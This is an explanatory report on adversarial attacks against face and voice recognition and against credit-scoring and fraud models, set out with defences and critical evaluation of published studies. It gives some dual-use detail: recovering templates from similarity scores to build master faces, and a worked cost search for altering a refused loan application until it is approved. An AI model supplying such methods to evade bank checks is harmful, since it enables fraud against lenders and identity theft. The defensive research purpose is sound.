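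How researchers prepare images can also distort transfer rates. A deployed system usually finds the face, straightens it and crops the picture before computing a template. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* that most of the published photo-protection methods they examined skip at least part of this preparation. A standard dodging attack succeeded 54.8% of the time when they scored whole photos, but 24.4% of the time when they first straightened and cropped the same files realistically. Resizing the face on a different grid disrupted the fine pattern of changes.

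The researchers avoided this loss by including the straightening and cropping in the attack's own calculation, which raised success to 74.6%. The same correction raised success by 24 to 58 percentage points against a commercial system and three newer recognisers. For impersonation, the larger error came from the thresholds. These had been copied from paper to paper and let through more false matches than the intended 1%. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' reproductions of two published methods, correcting the thresholds lowered success rates from about 30% to about 14%.

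### Altered voices

Voice recognisers also compare templates, so the same calculations work on sound. Attackers usually clone the victim's voice, then alter the clone to get past software that detects synthetic speech.

In 2023 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo identified traces that reveal synthetic speech and wrote a program to remove them. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, the method succeeded up to 99% of the time within six tries against weaker systems. Against Amazon Connect's voice check, it succeeded in 10% of four-second attacks and in over 40% within thirty seconds. Repetition alone could explain the higher figure, since five independent tries at 10% each would give 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. If a bank locked the account after two failures, the attacker's chance of success would be 19% on the same assumption.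 AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives 20 May 2026 as the date support for the service ends.

Kassis and Hengartner's attacker needed recordings of the victim but no knowledge of the model. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, object that success over several tries is weak evidence of how well a single attempt works. They add that one version of the attack requires a phone with its normal restrictions removed, and that financial apps block such phones.

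One paper's attack needs about ten seconds of the victim's speech. It alters the quiet parts of a cloned recording, submits the result and uses the system's answer to choose the next alteration, for up to 300 submissions. It succeeded 98% of the time against Microsoft's voice-comparison service, though the paper does not report how many unaltered clones the service would have accepted. Against systems that combined voice comparison with a detector of synthetic speech, success on one dataset ranged from 30% to 97%. Combining the two can make the attack harder, because changes strong enough to defeat a good detector may also make the clone sound less like the victim. A limit on failed attempts would prevent most of the 300 submissions.

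White-box attacks also exist for voice recognition. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats their results as an upper bound because companies rarely expose their models. A loudspeaker and a room distort small changes in sound, much as a printer distorts small changes in colour. Some attackers account for the room's echo when they calculate the changes, but the equipment and background noise can still make the attack fail.

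### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training exposes a network to altered inputs while it learns. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write the standard version as a minimisation over worst-case changes, which in slightly different notation is:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for the change added to the image. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E means the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted change. The outer minimum means adjusting θ to make the average of that loss as small as possible. Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so developers approximate it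 with projected gradient descent. Every training step then includes an attack, which makes training slow. Developers also use the method for credit models.

The network learns to resist mainly the kind of change in its training. A limit on each pixel does not describe an older-looking face or a turned head, so Shapira and colleagues trained on such edits directly. Each recogniser took about four days on eight graphics processors. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of both the model and the defence. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that one recogniser still matched:

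| Photos and strength of the edit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First set, no attack | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| First set, moderate | 83.8% | 91.7% |
| First set, strongest | 39.5% | 50.7% |
| Second set, no attack | 100% | 100% |
| Second set, moderate | 72.4% | 81.4% |
| Second set, strongest | 34.6% | 35.3% |

The training helped against moderate edits on both sets without harming normal accuracy. It added about 11 percentage points against the strongest edits on the first set, where the recogniser still missed nearly half the pairs, and less than one point on the second. People also found the most heavily edited faces much harder to match, so not all of those failures are the software's fault. The test used only 372 pairs and covered digital dodging, not impersonation, which a bank worried about account theft would want tested in the same way.

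### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many earlier defences looked much stronger than this. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all supposedly safe against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye's team broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

If software rounds each pixel's brightness to one of ten levels before recognition, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But the network behind the rounding is as sensitive as before, so an attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the direction and apply it only when checking the result. Defences that add random noise fail in a similar way, because the attacker can average the gradient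 over many random draws.

If a defence's test results show that an attack with full knowledge of the system does worse than one without, or that an attack with no limit on its changes to the image sometimes fails, the attack has probably got stuck. Adversarial training passed such checks. In Athalye and colleagues' tests, a network trained this way still classified 47% of small everyday pictures correctly under attack.

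How well a face recognition defence works still depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an undefended recogniser matched 38% of genuine pairs under the strongest version of one attack. Adversarial training raised this to 88.9% when the attacker did not know about the defence, but only to 50% when the attacker did. A defence that tries to clean the image before recognition raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against one attack and lowered it by up to 6 points against another. A vendor who reports only the favourable test could badly mislead a bank.

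### Guarantees within a radius

Certified robustness uses a proof instead of a test against known attacks. A certificate of radius r guarantees that the decision on a given input stays the same under any change of size r or less.

In the two-number recogniser, the attacker's score reaches the 0.40 needed for a match when the first number of the template rises from 0.28 to about 0.419. If no pixel changes by more than r, the first number can rise by at most 20r, so no change of 0.0069 or less per pixel can produce a match. The earlier attack changed each pixel by 0.01, so the guarantee did not cover it.

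Such bounds are much harder to calculate for a real network. Randomised smoothing avoids this difficulty by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and taking the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small enough change to the input cannot overturn it. A formula converts the margin into a radius, the size of change within which the answer stays the same, with high statistical confidence.

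A certificate covers only the kind and size of change it specifies. One that covers small changes to each pixel gives no protection against brightly patterned glasses, which change a few pixels a great deal. A certificate also doesn't establish that the original decision was right, so a convincing deepfake of the victim could receive a certified match. Shapira and colleagues' defence offers no certified guarantee, and they suggest smoothing as future work. In work on voices, Kamel and colleagues also leave training on their altered recordings to future research.

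### Fawkes and the question of abuse

Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to people's photos before they post them online. It is meant to frustrate companies that collect photos without consent to build face-recognition systems. If a company trains its system on the altered photos, the system learns a false version of the person's face and may fail to recognise them in a new, unaltered photo. Fawkes works partly by poisoning the training data. People had downloaded it more than 840,000 times by May 2022.

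Altering a photo of oneself to avoid being identified is an adversarial attack by the definition used here, because the user deliberately causes a system to decide wrongly. But it is hard to call it abuse, because the user takes no money, deceives nobody who has agreed to rely on the photo, and only avoids an identification they never consented to. Someone who alters a selfie to get past a bank's search for duplicate accounts may use much the same mathematics, but they deceive a bank that is entitled to a true answer. Whether an alteration is abusive depends on that entitlement and on the harm, and a detector cannot determine either from the pixels.

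The protection also weakens if the company has unaltered photos of the same person. It may fail later too, because the company can keep improving its software while a photo already online stays the same. Shapira and colleagues found that their hardened recognisers still identified faces that people might have edited for privacy. Training that helps a bank resist altered selfies would therefore also help a company recognise people who have tried to opt out.

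## Faces that match several people, and what similarity scores give away

An impersonator usually needs a photo or recording of the victim. A master face is an artificial face designed to match many strangers, so an attacker can try it on an account without knowing what the customer looks like. A morph blends photos of two people into one portrait that resembles both, so that both can use the same passport. A reconstructed face is an image that an attacker calculates from a stolen template to pass as the person enrolled with it.

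| Fake | What the attacker needs | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Master face | Public face photos and a recogniser similar to the target's | The face match at login |
| Morph | Photos of two people and a way to get the blend onto a document | The issuing of the document, then every face match against it |
| Reconstructed face | The victim's template and a way to run photos through the same recogniser | The template database, then the face match at login |

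Template inversion can also be used to make morphs. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) averages two people's templates and reconstructs a face from the result.

### The dispute over master faces

The idea of one face that matches many people came from fingerprints. Phone sensors are small and read only part of a finger, and researchers found that one artificial partial print could match many users. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) applied the idea to faces. An image generator produced faces, and a search program kept those that matched the most people. In some cases a single face matched more than 20% of the people in a standard collection of 5,749, at a threshold where a random face would match about 0.1%.

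Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, suggested that master faces come from crowded regions of a recogniser's template space, where many people have similar templates. When they simulated showing master faces to a camera, the faces generally still matched.

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested master faces published by two teams against six recognisers from 2019 to 2021. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average. One of the teams had reported 17% to 22% on its older recognisers. The highest new figure is above the 0.1% expected by chance, but the test counted a person as matched if any one of their photos matched, which makes chance matches more likely. The similarity scores looked like those between strangers.

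Terhörst and colleagues also used geometry to argue that a master face would match only a tiny share of people if a recogniser separated everyone perfectly. As templates got longer, the number of people such a recogniser could tell apart would grow exponentially, while the number close to any one face would grow much more slowly. But they calculated this only for templates of 3 to 10 numbers and extrapolated to hundreds, and real recognisers do not separate people perfectly.

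More importantly, they did not create new master faces for the six recognisers, and they acknowledged that a face optimised for one recogniser might still work against it. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) still described the attack as feasible and reported a three-dimensional master face that matched over 32% of one collection. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) tested its method on FaceNet, which dates from 2015, to allow comparison with an earlier attack whose nine faces had matched 43.8% of people. Neither result settled whether the attack could work against a modern recogniser whose details the attacker did not know.

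### Covering many people with a few faces

In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) tailored master faces to the face recognition system they were attacking. Many companies rent face comparison from suppliers such as Amazon or Tencent, and outsiders can often find out which supplier a company uses. An attacker can then buy the same service and study it using photos of other people.

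A face matches every template that points in nearly the same direction as its own. The attacker wants a few faces that together match as many people as possible. Finding the best set is impractical, but the attacker can repeatedly choose the face that matches the most people not yet matched. Suppose face A matches customers 1 to 4, face B matches customers 2 to 5, and face C matches customers 6 and 7. After choosing A, the attacker chooses C, which adds two customers, over B, which adds only one. This rule always covers at least 63% as many people as the best set from the same candidates.

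Paik and Hwang applied it to one photo each of 93,431 people from a public collection. They expected the regions crowded in that collection to be crowded among a company's customers too.

### How scores reveal templates

The attacker sees only the similarity scores between pairs of photos, not the service's templates, but the scores are enough to reconstruct how the templates are arranged relative to one another. Suppose each template is a vector of two numbers with length 1, and the attacker submits photos A, B and C. A and B score 0.6, B and C score 0.8, and A and C score 0.

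The attacker can place A at (1, 0). To score 0.6 with A, B must be at (0.6, 0.8) or its mirror image, (0.6, −0.8), and the attacker may choose either. If the attacker chooses (0.6, 0.8), only (0, 1) gives C the right scores with both A and B.

| Photo | The attacker's version | The service's template |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

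The attacker's version is the real arrangement rotated by 90 degrees. Rotation doesn't change the angles between photos, so the scores stay the same, and a direction that matches many people in one version matches the same people in the other. If the threshold is 0.70, a face at M = (0.71, 0.71) matches all three photos. It scores 0.71 with A and C and 0.99 with B, even though A and C score 0 with each other.

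The attacker still needs an image that produces M. They can locate any new photo from its scores with A and B. For example, a photo that scores 0.8 with A and 0.96 with B must be at (0.8, 0.6), so it would score 0.99 with M. The attacker can calculate any image's score with M this way, and software can use the scores with M to reconstruct a suitable face.

For longer templates, let T be a matrix with the hidden templates of the attacker's reference photos as its columns. The scores form the matrix S = TᵀT. The attacker calculates a matrix L for which LᵀL = S, and linear algebra guarantees that L = RT, where R is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. A new photo with hidden template z has the scores Tᵀz with the reference photos, which give its rotated template:

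Rz = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ Tᵀz

Recovering a template exactly requires as many suitable reference photos as the template has numbers. With fewer, the attacker gets an incomplete version that can still be useful. Amazon reports a confidence score instead of the cosine, so the researchers converted it to a cosine with an estimated formula, which introduced errors.

### A larger chance that is still small

Paik and Hwang compared master faces with randomly chosen faces on three openly available recognisers and Amazon's face-comparison service, with 5, 10 or 30 tries per account. Against Amazon and the open recogniser ElasticFace, master faces succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as random faces at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 1 in 100,000. The Amazon queries cost about $100 in total, which the attacker pays only once.

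The next table gives the share of people impersonated at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, in a test collection of 10,572 people:

| Tries | Amazon, random faces | Amazon, master faces | ElasticFace, random faces | ElasticFace, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055% | 0.158% | 0.055% | 0.445% |
| 10 | 0.111% | 0.328% | 0.111% | 0.788% |
| 30 | 0.332% | 1.039% | 0.331% | 2.197% |

Even in the attacker's best case, the attack fails against about 98 of every 100 people. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, it succeeded against 0.014% to 0.285% of people in the two test collections, or about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 350. The gain matters more to someone who attacks many accounts. If the bank had no other check, 30 tries on each of a million accounts would produce about 10,400 successes instead of 3,300, based on the Amazon figures in the table.

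The multiples at the stricter threshold are uncertain because they come from very few matches. The highest, 9.50, comes from a success rate of 0.076% on at most 13,233 photos, or about ten matches at most. With ten tries instead of five, the rate in the same test fell to 0.049%, although more tries should help the attacker. The researchers also reported results for the settings that had worked best, which may slightly overstate the attack's success.

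All the tests used digital images and covered only the face comparison. A real attacker would also have to get each master face past liveness detection, and Paik and Hwang did not attack any deployed system. Their master faces for Amazon look like white men, yet they match women and people of other ethnic backgrounds. An employee who compared the pictures would immediately notice many of these false matches.

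The risk rises in a one-to-many search. Five master faces that together match 0.158% of people would have a 79% chance of opening a door that admits any of 1,000 employees. Five random faces would have a 42% chance.

### Limits on tries, scores and suppliers' names

In the table, cutting the number of tries from 30 to 5 lowers the success rate against Amazon from 1.039% to 0.158%. Because an attacker can spread the tries over many accounts, a bank should also look for similar faces in failed logins to different accounts. A stricter threshold also helps. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, 30 tries against Amazon succeeded for 0.153% of the same people. The stricter threshold reduced accuracy only slightly on everyday photos, but on pairs taken decades apart, the share of genuine matches that Amazon's service recognised fell from 95.6% to 93.7%.

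A supplier could round its scores, add random noise or return only a yes or no. Paik and Hwang suggest adding noise but did not test it. They attribute their weaker results against Amazon to errors in converting its confidence scores. But they also used fewer reference photos in that test and skipped a final improvement step to save money, so the errors may not explain the whole difference. An attacker could average out noise that changed with every query. Less precise scores would also make it harder for honest companies to set their own thresholds.

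Hiding the supplier's name would give only limited protection. The researchers also made master faces on a different recogniser, without querying the target. With 30 tries, these faces impersonated 1.639% of people against ElasticFace and 0.568% against Amazon. They kept about 70% of the gain over random faces against ElasticFace and about a third against Amazon, although with fewer tries they sometimes did worse than random faces against Amazon. Much of the improvement over earlier master faces therefore seems to come from the better covering method. Privacy rules may also require a company to name the supplier that processes its customers' face data.

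### Faces reconstructed from stolen templates

A template can contain enough information to reconstruct a recognisable face. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes that the attacker has stolen a template and can run other photos through the same recogniser to get their templates. The attacker then uses many of these photo-template pairs to train a network that turns a template back into a photo. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) is another such method.

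*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) distinguishes between a reconstructed image that matches the photo used to make the template and one that matches a different photo of the same person. The second is harder to achieve, but it makes a theft more damaging, because a template stolen from one company might help an attacker log in at another.

An attacker may not need to steal the template. *SlerpFace* (2024) lists several attacks that reconstruct a face from similarity scores. If a login page displayed the score against the customer's stored template, an attacker could use repeated attempts to locate that template, just as the scores of 0.8 and 0.96 located the new photo. A login page should therefore show only whether the attempt succeeded.

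Customers cannot change their faces after a theft as they would a password. Template protection transforms each template so that the bank can still compare it but a thief cannot easily reconstruct the face. After a theft, the bank can switch to a new transformation. A secret rotation would be the simplest choice, since it leaves every score unchanged, but a thief with photos of enough of the people whose rotated templates they stole could calculate the rotation and undo it. *SlerpFace* instead moves templates across the sphere towards random noise. Templates under comparison move in the same direction, which preserves the difference between a match and a non-match, but an image generator given the noisy template produces a different person's face.

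A bank can also rely on the phone's own face unlock, which keeps the template in protected hardware on the phone, so the bank has no templates to lose. However, the phone only confirms that the face belongs to someone enrolled on it, who may not be the person the bank identified when it opened the account.

### Morphs in genuine documents

Suppose a fraudster wants an account under an accomplice's clean name. The accomplice applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces, and the authority issues a genuine passport. When the fraudster opens the account, the document check finds no forgery and the selfie matches the portrait. Reading the passport's chip does not help, because the chip stores the same morph.

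Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, write that nobody knows how common morphs are. The cases they cite, including one in which activists got a photomontage into a passport, were discovered during ordinary border and immigration checks. Morphs work best when the two people are the same sex and have similar ages and ethnic backgrounds.

People are poor at spotting morphs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as photos of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs beforehand helped only slightly. Recognition software has the same weakness, since a morph's template can lie between those of two people. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational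 morph detection*, leading recognisers have become much more accurate over seven years but hardly any better at rejecting morphs. Recognisers can also confuse relatives. In a NIST presentation, two of them falsely matched twins, and also two sisters, at a threshold meant to allow fewer than one false match in two million comparisons.

Dedicated detectors examine either the suspect photo alone or the suspect photo together with a live one. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (2020), Ngan, Grother and colleagues found that single-photo detectors generally missed over 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photos. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of morphs made with the university's own method. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best single-photo detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs from software they had trained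 on, but well below 40% from unfamiliar software. The best two-photo detectors caught 72% to 90% and were more consistent.

A bank that takes a selfie has the second photo that a two-photo morph detector needs. In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST gave the example of a leading detector of this kind that catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos. If 10 of every 100,000 applicants used a morph, it would catch about 7 of them and flag about 1,000 honest people. Ngan suggests running such detectors in the background first and investigating flagged cases afterwards, so that a false alarm does not stop anyone at the counter.

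Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of documents one of the most effective defences. An official or a vetted photographer can take the portrait in person and send it directly to the passport authority. A secure photo booth is less reliable, because an applicant could fool it by holding up a screen showing a morph, unless the booth can detect this. In-person capture means longer journeys for some applicants, and a bank cannot impose it on a passport authority. Ngan and Grother suggest that border gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photos under supervision. A bank could likewise reserve its extra checks for documents from countries that let applicants supply their own photos.

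## Altered loan applications and card payments

Credit and fraud models take in a row of a table, with entries such as income, debts, payment amount and type of phone, whereas face recognisers take in pixels. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that proposed 61 attacks on models that use tabular data. Only five of the studies focused on finance.

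### Why a table is not a picture

An attacker who injects an image can change every pixel slightly, but a loan applicant can alter only the features they control, such as stated income. Each altered value must still be valid, so an age has to be a whole number and an applicant can have only one employment status. The values must also be consistent with one another. If a form asks for mortgage debt, card debt and total debt, an attacker who lowers either of the first two must also lower the total.

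Fraud models calculate many of their inputs from others, so raising a payment from $50 to $500 also raises the customer's average spending for the week. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) therefore updates the calculated inputs to reflect each change to the original data before training a fraud model on the altered data.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) limit the attacker by the cost of each change, which can be money, effort or a higher risk of getting caught. A limit on visible change makes sense for a selfie but means little for loan applications and card payments. If a fraudulent $200 payment comes from an Android phone, for example, it is hard to say whether switching to an iPhone is a small change or a large one. Such a limit also ignores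 the attacker's gain, since a thief who gets $2,000 past the detector has done better than one who gets $201 past it. Usually nobody would see the change anyway, because investigators review only the most suspicious payments.

### The attack as a search

If x is the true application, the attacker looks for an altered version x′ that satisfies

x′ ∈ A(x), p(x′) < t and c(x, x′) ≤ B

Here A(x) is the set of versions the attacker could submit, p is the estimated probability of default, t is the lender's threshold, c is the cost of the changes and B is the attacker's budget. For an attacker who seeks profit, Kireev and colleagues replace the last condition with g − c(x, x′) ≥ m, where g is the gain from a successful attack and m is the smallest profit the attacker would accept. Someone who plans never to repay a $6,000 loan can spend far more on the attack than a borrower who would save $300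 in interest.

Take an invented lender whose model uses three features:

z = −2.1 − 0.4 × income + 2 × card use + 0.5 × late payments

Income is measured in thousands of dollars a month, and card use is the share of the card limit that the applicant owes. As before, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the lender approves loans with p below 11.8%. An applicant earns $4,000 a month, owes 80% of a $10,000 card limit and has one late payment on file. That gives z = −1.6 and a risk of p = 16.8%, so the lender refuses the loan.

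The applicant cannot change the late payment. The lender accepts stated incomes up to $4,500 without proof, and the applicant values the risk of overstating income within that limit at $10. A forged payslip for a higher income costs $150. The applicant can also move card debt elsewhere for a month, in steps of five percentage points of the card limit, at $20 a step.

| Change | Cost | Estimated risk | Decision |
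|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 16.8% | Refused |
| State an income of $4,500 | $10 | 14.2% | Refused |
| Lower card use to 65% | $60 | 13.0% | Refused |
| Both of these | $70 | 10.9% | Approved |
| Lower card use to 55% | $100 | 10.9% | Approved |
| State $5,250 with a forged payslip | $150 | 10.9% | Approved |

With dozens of features, there are too many combinations to list, so Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change that moves the score most per dollar spent. Stating an income of $4,500 lowers the risk by 0.26 percentage points per dollar, while moving card debt lowers it by less than 0.07. The search therefore changes the income first and then lowers card use step by step until the lender approves, at a total cost of $70. In their tests, keeping 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one did not noticeably raise the success rate.

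In these studies, the attacker sees the model's exact score after every query, and one attack can take thousands of queries. A loan applicant normally learns only whether the lender approved the loan, and can apply only a limited number of times. A real attacker would therefore have to practise on a substitute model or copy what worked for others.

### Three borrowers with the same score

Suppose three people start in the same position as this applicant. Anna keeps her $4,000 salary and submits the forged payslip for $5,250. Ben borrows $2,500 from his brother, pays his card down to 55% just before he applies, then runs the debt up again to repay his brother. Carla pays off $2,500 from her wages over a year and keeps her card use at 55%. The model estimates the same risk, 10.9%, for all three.

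Anna is lying, and Carla has really improved her finances. Ben is gaming the model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as gaining an unintended advantage without dishonesty or breaking the rules. Ben's card balance on the day is accurate, but he deliberately obtained a loan that the lender would have refused if it had known about his brother, so this is still evasion by the definition used here. If the form asked about other debts and he left his brother out, he also lied.

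Ben's and Carla's applications contain the same three numbers, so no model that uses only those numbers can tell them apart. Checking payslips would stop Anna but not Ben. To distinguish Ben from Carla, the lender needs another piece of information, such as average card use over the past year.

Even Carla's true risk may not have fallen to 10.9%. The model's weights reflect which borrowers repaid in the past. People with low card balances may repay more often because they are careful with money, and paying off one card does not make someone more careful.

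### Setting a threshold that people will game

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a two-move game. The lender publishes a rule, and each applicant then decides whether to alter their features. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection is worth −1, so the applicant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The lender wants to classify people by their original features, and it can choose a rule that accounts for the changes it expects applicants to make.

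For example, a lender might want to accept everyone with a true credit score of 650 or more. Raising the score artificially costs $50 a point, and the loan is worth $500 to each applicant, so nobody will buy more than nine points. If the lender sets the threshold at 650, everyone with a true score of 641 or more gets in. If it sets the threshold at 659, people with a true score of 650 will pay to reach it but people with 649 won't, so the lender accepts exactly the applicants it wants.

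However, the qualified applicant with 650 has to spend $450 on gaming to get a loan that would have required no such spending if nobody gamed the system. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes the effort a qualified person would need to make, which earlier work called the social burden, from the effort they actually make. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) considers groups that face different costs. If some applicants must pay $100 per point, they can afford only four points, so the lender will refuse those with true scores of 650 to 654 even though they qualify.

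A lender can discourage gaming by making the decision partly random. Suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0% at a score of 640 to 100% at 660. Each extra point in that range is then worth 5% of $500, or $25, which is less than it costs, so no applicant pays to raise their score. But chance then decides many cases near the threshold, and a qualified applicant with a score of 652 has a 40% risk of refusal.

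Lenders often keep their models secret instead. Hardt and colleagues object that details leak and that outsiders can work out much of a rule from its decisions. When applicants must estimate the rule from examples, as in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), secrecy can also hurt qualified people. Someone with a true score of 650 who wrongly believes 655 is enough will spend $250 to reach it and still be refused.

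Moving the threshold works when each possible application can be assigned a price and the cost of changing one into another depends only on the difference between their prices. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places the game within a wider class of problems in which publishing a prediction changes the data. A lender faces such a problem when it retrains its model on gamed applications.

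Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, not on loans. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the costs of gaming were only roughly estimated. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attacks at that cost also withstands the same attacks if they cost more.

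### Four attacks on Lending Club data

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a more elaborate kind of network) on about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with individual lenders. Borrowers had failed to repay about a fifth of the loans.

The researchers used four attacks. As with faces, the fast gradient sign method alters the input in one step and projected gradient descent does so in many. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an application across the model's threshold, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen items to their lowest or highest value and needs no knowledge of the model. The attacks could alter only income, the ratio of debt payments to income, card balance,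 card use, loan purpose and postcode.

They trained each model on clean data, on data with 20% attacked examples of one kind, and on a mixture of attacks, then tested every version on all five kinds of data. The table gives the percentage of defaults that each version caught:

| Model and training data | Clean | One step | Many steps | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression:** clean | 75.8 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
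| One step | 71.0 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| Many steps | 74.5 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 76.8 | 72.2 |
| DeepFool | 76.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 75.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 59.9 | 72.9 |
| Mixed | 74.6 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| **Neural network:** clean | 77.3 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| One step | 68.4 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
| Many steps | 71.3 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
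| DeepFool | 78.7 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 75.8 | 66.7 | 66.5 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Mixed | 71.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 69.6 |
| **Transformer:** clean | 75.9 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 |
| One step | 68.4 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| Many steps | 73.9 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| DeepFool | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 72.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 46.7 | 70.3 |
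| Mixed | 75.0 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 |

The DeepFool attack cut the clean-trained transformer's detection rate for defaults from 75.9% to 50.5%. A test set contained roughly 12,300 defaults, so the attack got about 3,100 more of them approved. The share of good loans that the model approved did not change, which indicates that the researchers altered only the applications of people who later defaulted.

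The 50.5% figure is uncertain because averages in the paper's appendix give 60.2% for the same result. They also give 64.4% instead of 75.1% for the clean-trained neural network under DeepFool. By those averages, logistic regression is the most vulnerable of the three models, at 56.1%. All three lose a substantial share of their detections to DeepFool, but the study gives no firm ranking of their vulnerability.

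The attacks may also be stronger than a real applicant could manage. Niewzwaag and colleagues describe the four numerical items as self-reported, but a September 2020 loan listing in LendingClub's *LC 424B3*, a securities filing, includes card balance and card use among the items a credit bureau reported. A borrower could influence those two items as Ben did, but couldn't change them by typing a different number.

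Both gradient attacks could move each item by up to a tenth of its range. Incomes in the raw data run up to $8.7 million, and the researchers do not state where they cut off implausible values. Even with a cut-off of $250,000, a tenth of the range would be about $25,000 a year, compared with a median income of $64,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and leave out much of what limits real fraud.

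### Why attacked defaults became easier to catch

The transformer trained on one-step attacks caught 68.4% of defaults in clean data and 94.4% in attacked data. Taken literally, these figures would mean that a defaulter who manipulated their application was much more likely to be refused than one who told the truth.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the gradient attacks shift the controllable items by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Only defaulters' applications carry the shift, so it identifies them. An attacker who noticed this could vary the size of the shift or change its direction.

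The paper does not state whether the researchers recomputed the attacks against each hardened model, but the logistic regression results show that they cannot have done so for that model. Because its weights are fixed, a gradient attack on it moves every item in the direction that lowers the estimated risk, so the share of defaulters caught can only fall or stay the same. After one-step training, however, that share rose from 71.0% to 86.8%, so the altered applications must have come from an attack on another model, most likely the one trained on clean data.

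The high figures for hardened models therefore measure only how well they recognise an old attack. As with the hardened face recognisers described earlier, much of the protection could disappear if the attacker knew about the defence and adapted to it. Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing attacks on defended models, using versions designed for each defence.

The same doubt applies to DeepFool. Niewzwaag and colleagues think that training on it truly hardened the models, because its changes are small and vary from case to case. But the logistic regression trained this way also caught slightly more attacked defaults than clean ones (76.8% against 76.5%), which suggests that those attacks were old too.

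Mixed training looks like the best choice for the transformer. It lowered performance on clean data by less than one percentage point and worked well against the gradient attacks and DeepFool, though it did not help against salt-and-pepper noise. After mixed training, the neural network caught 71.9% of defaults in clean data, compared with 77.3% after ordinary training.

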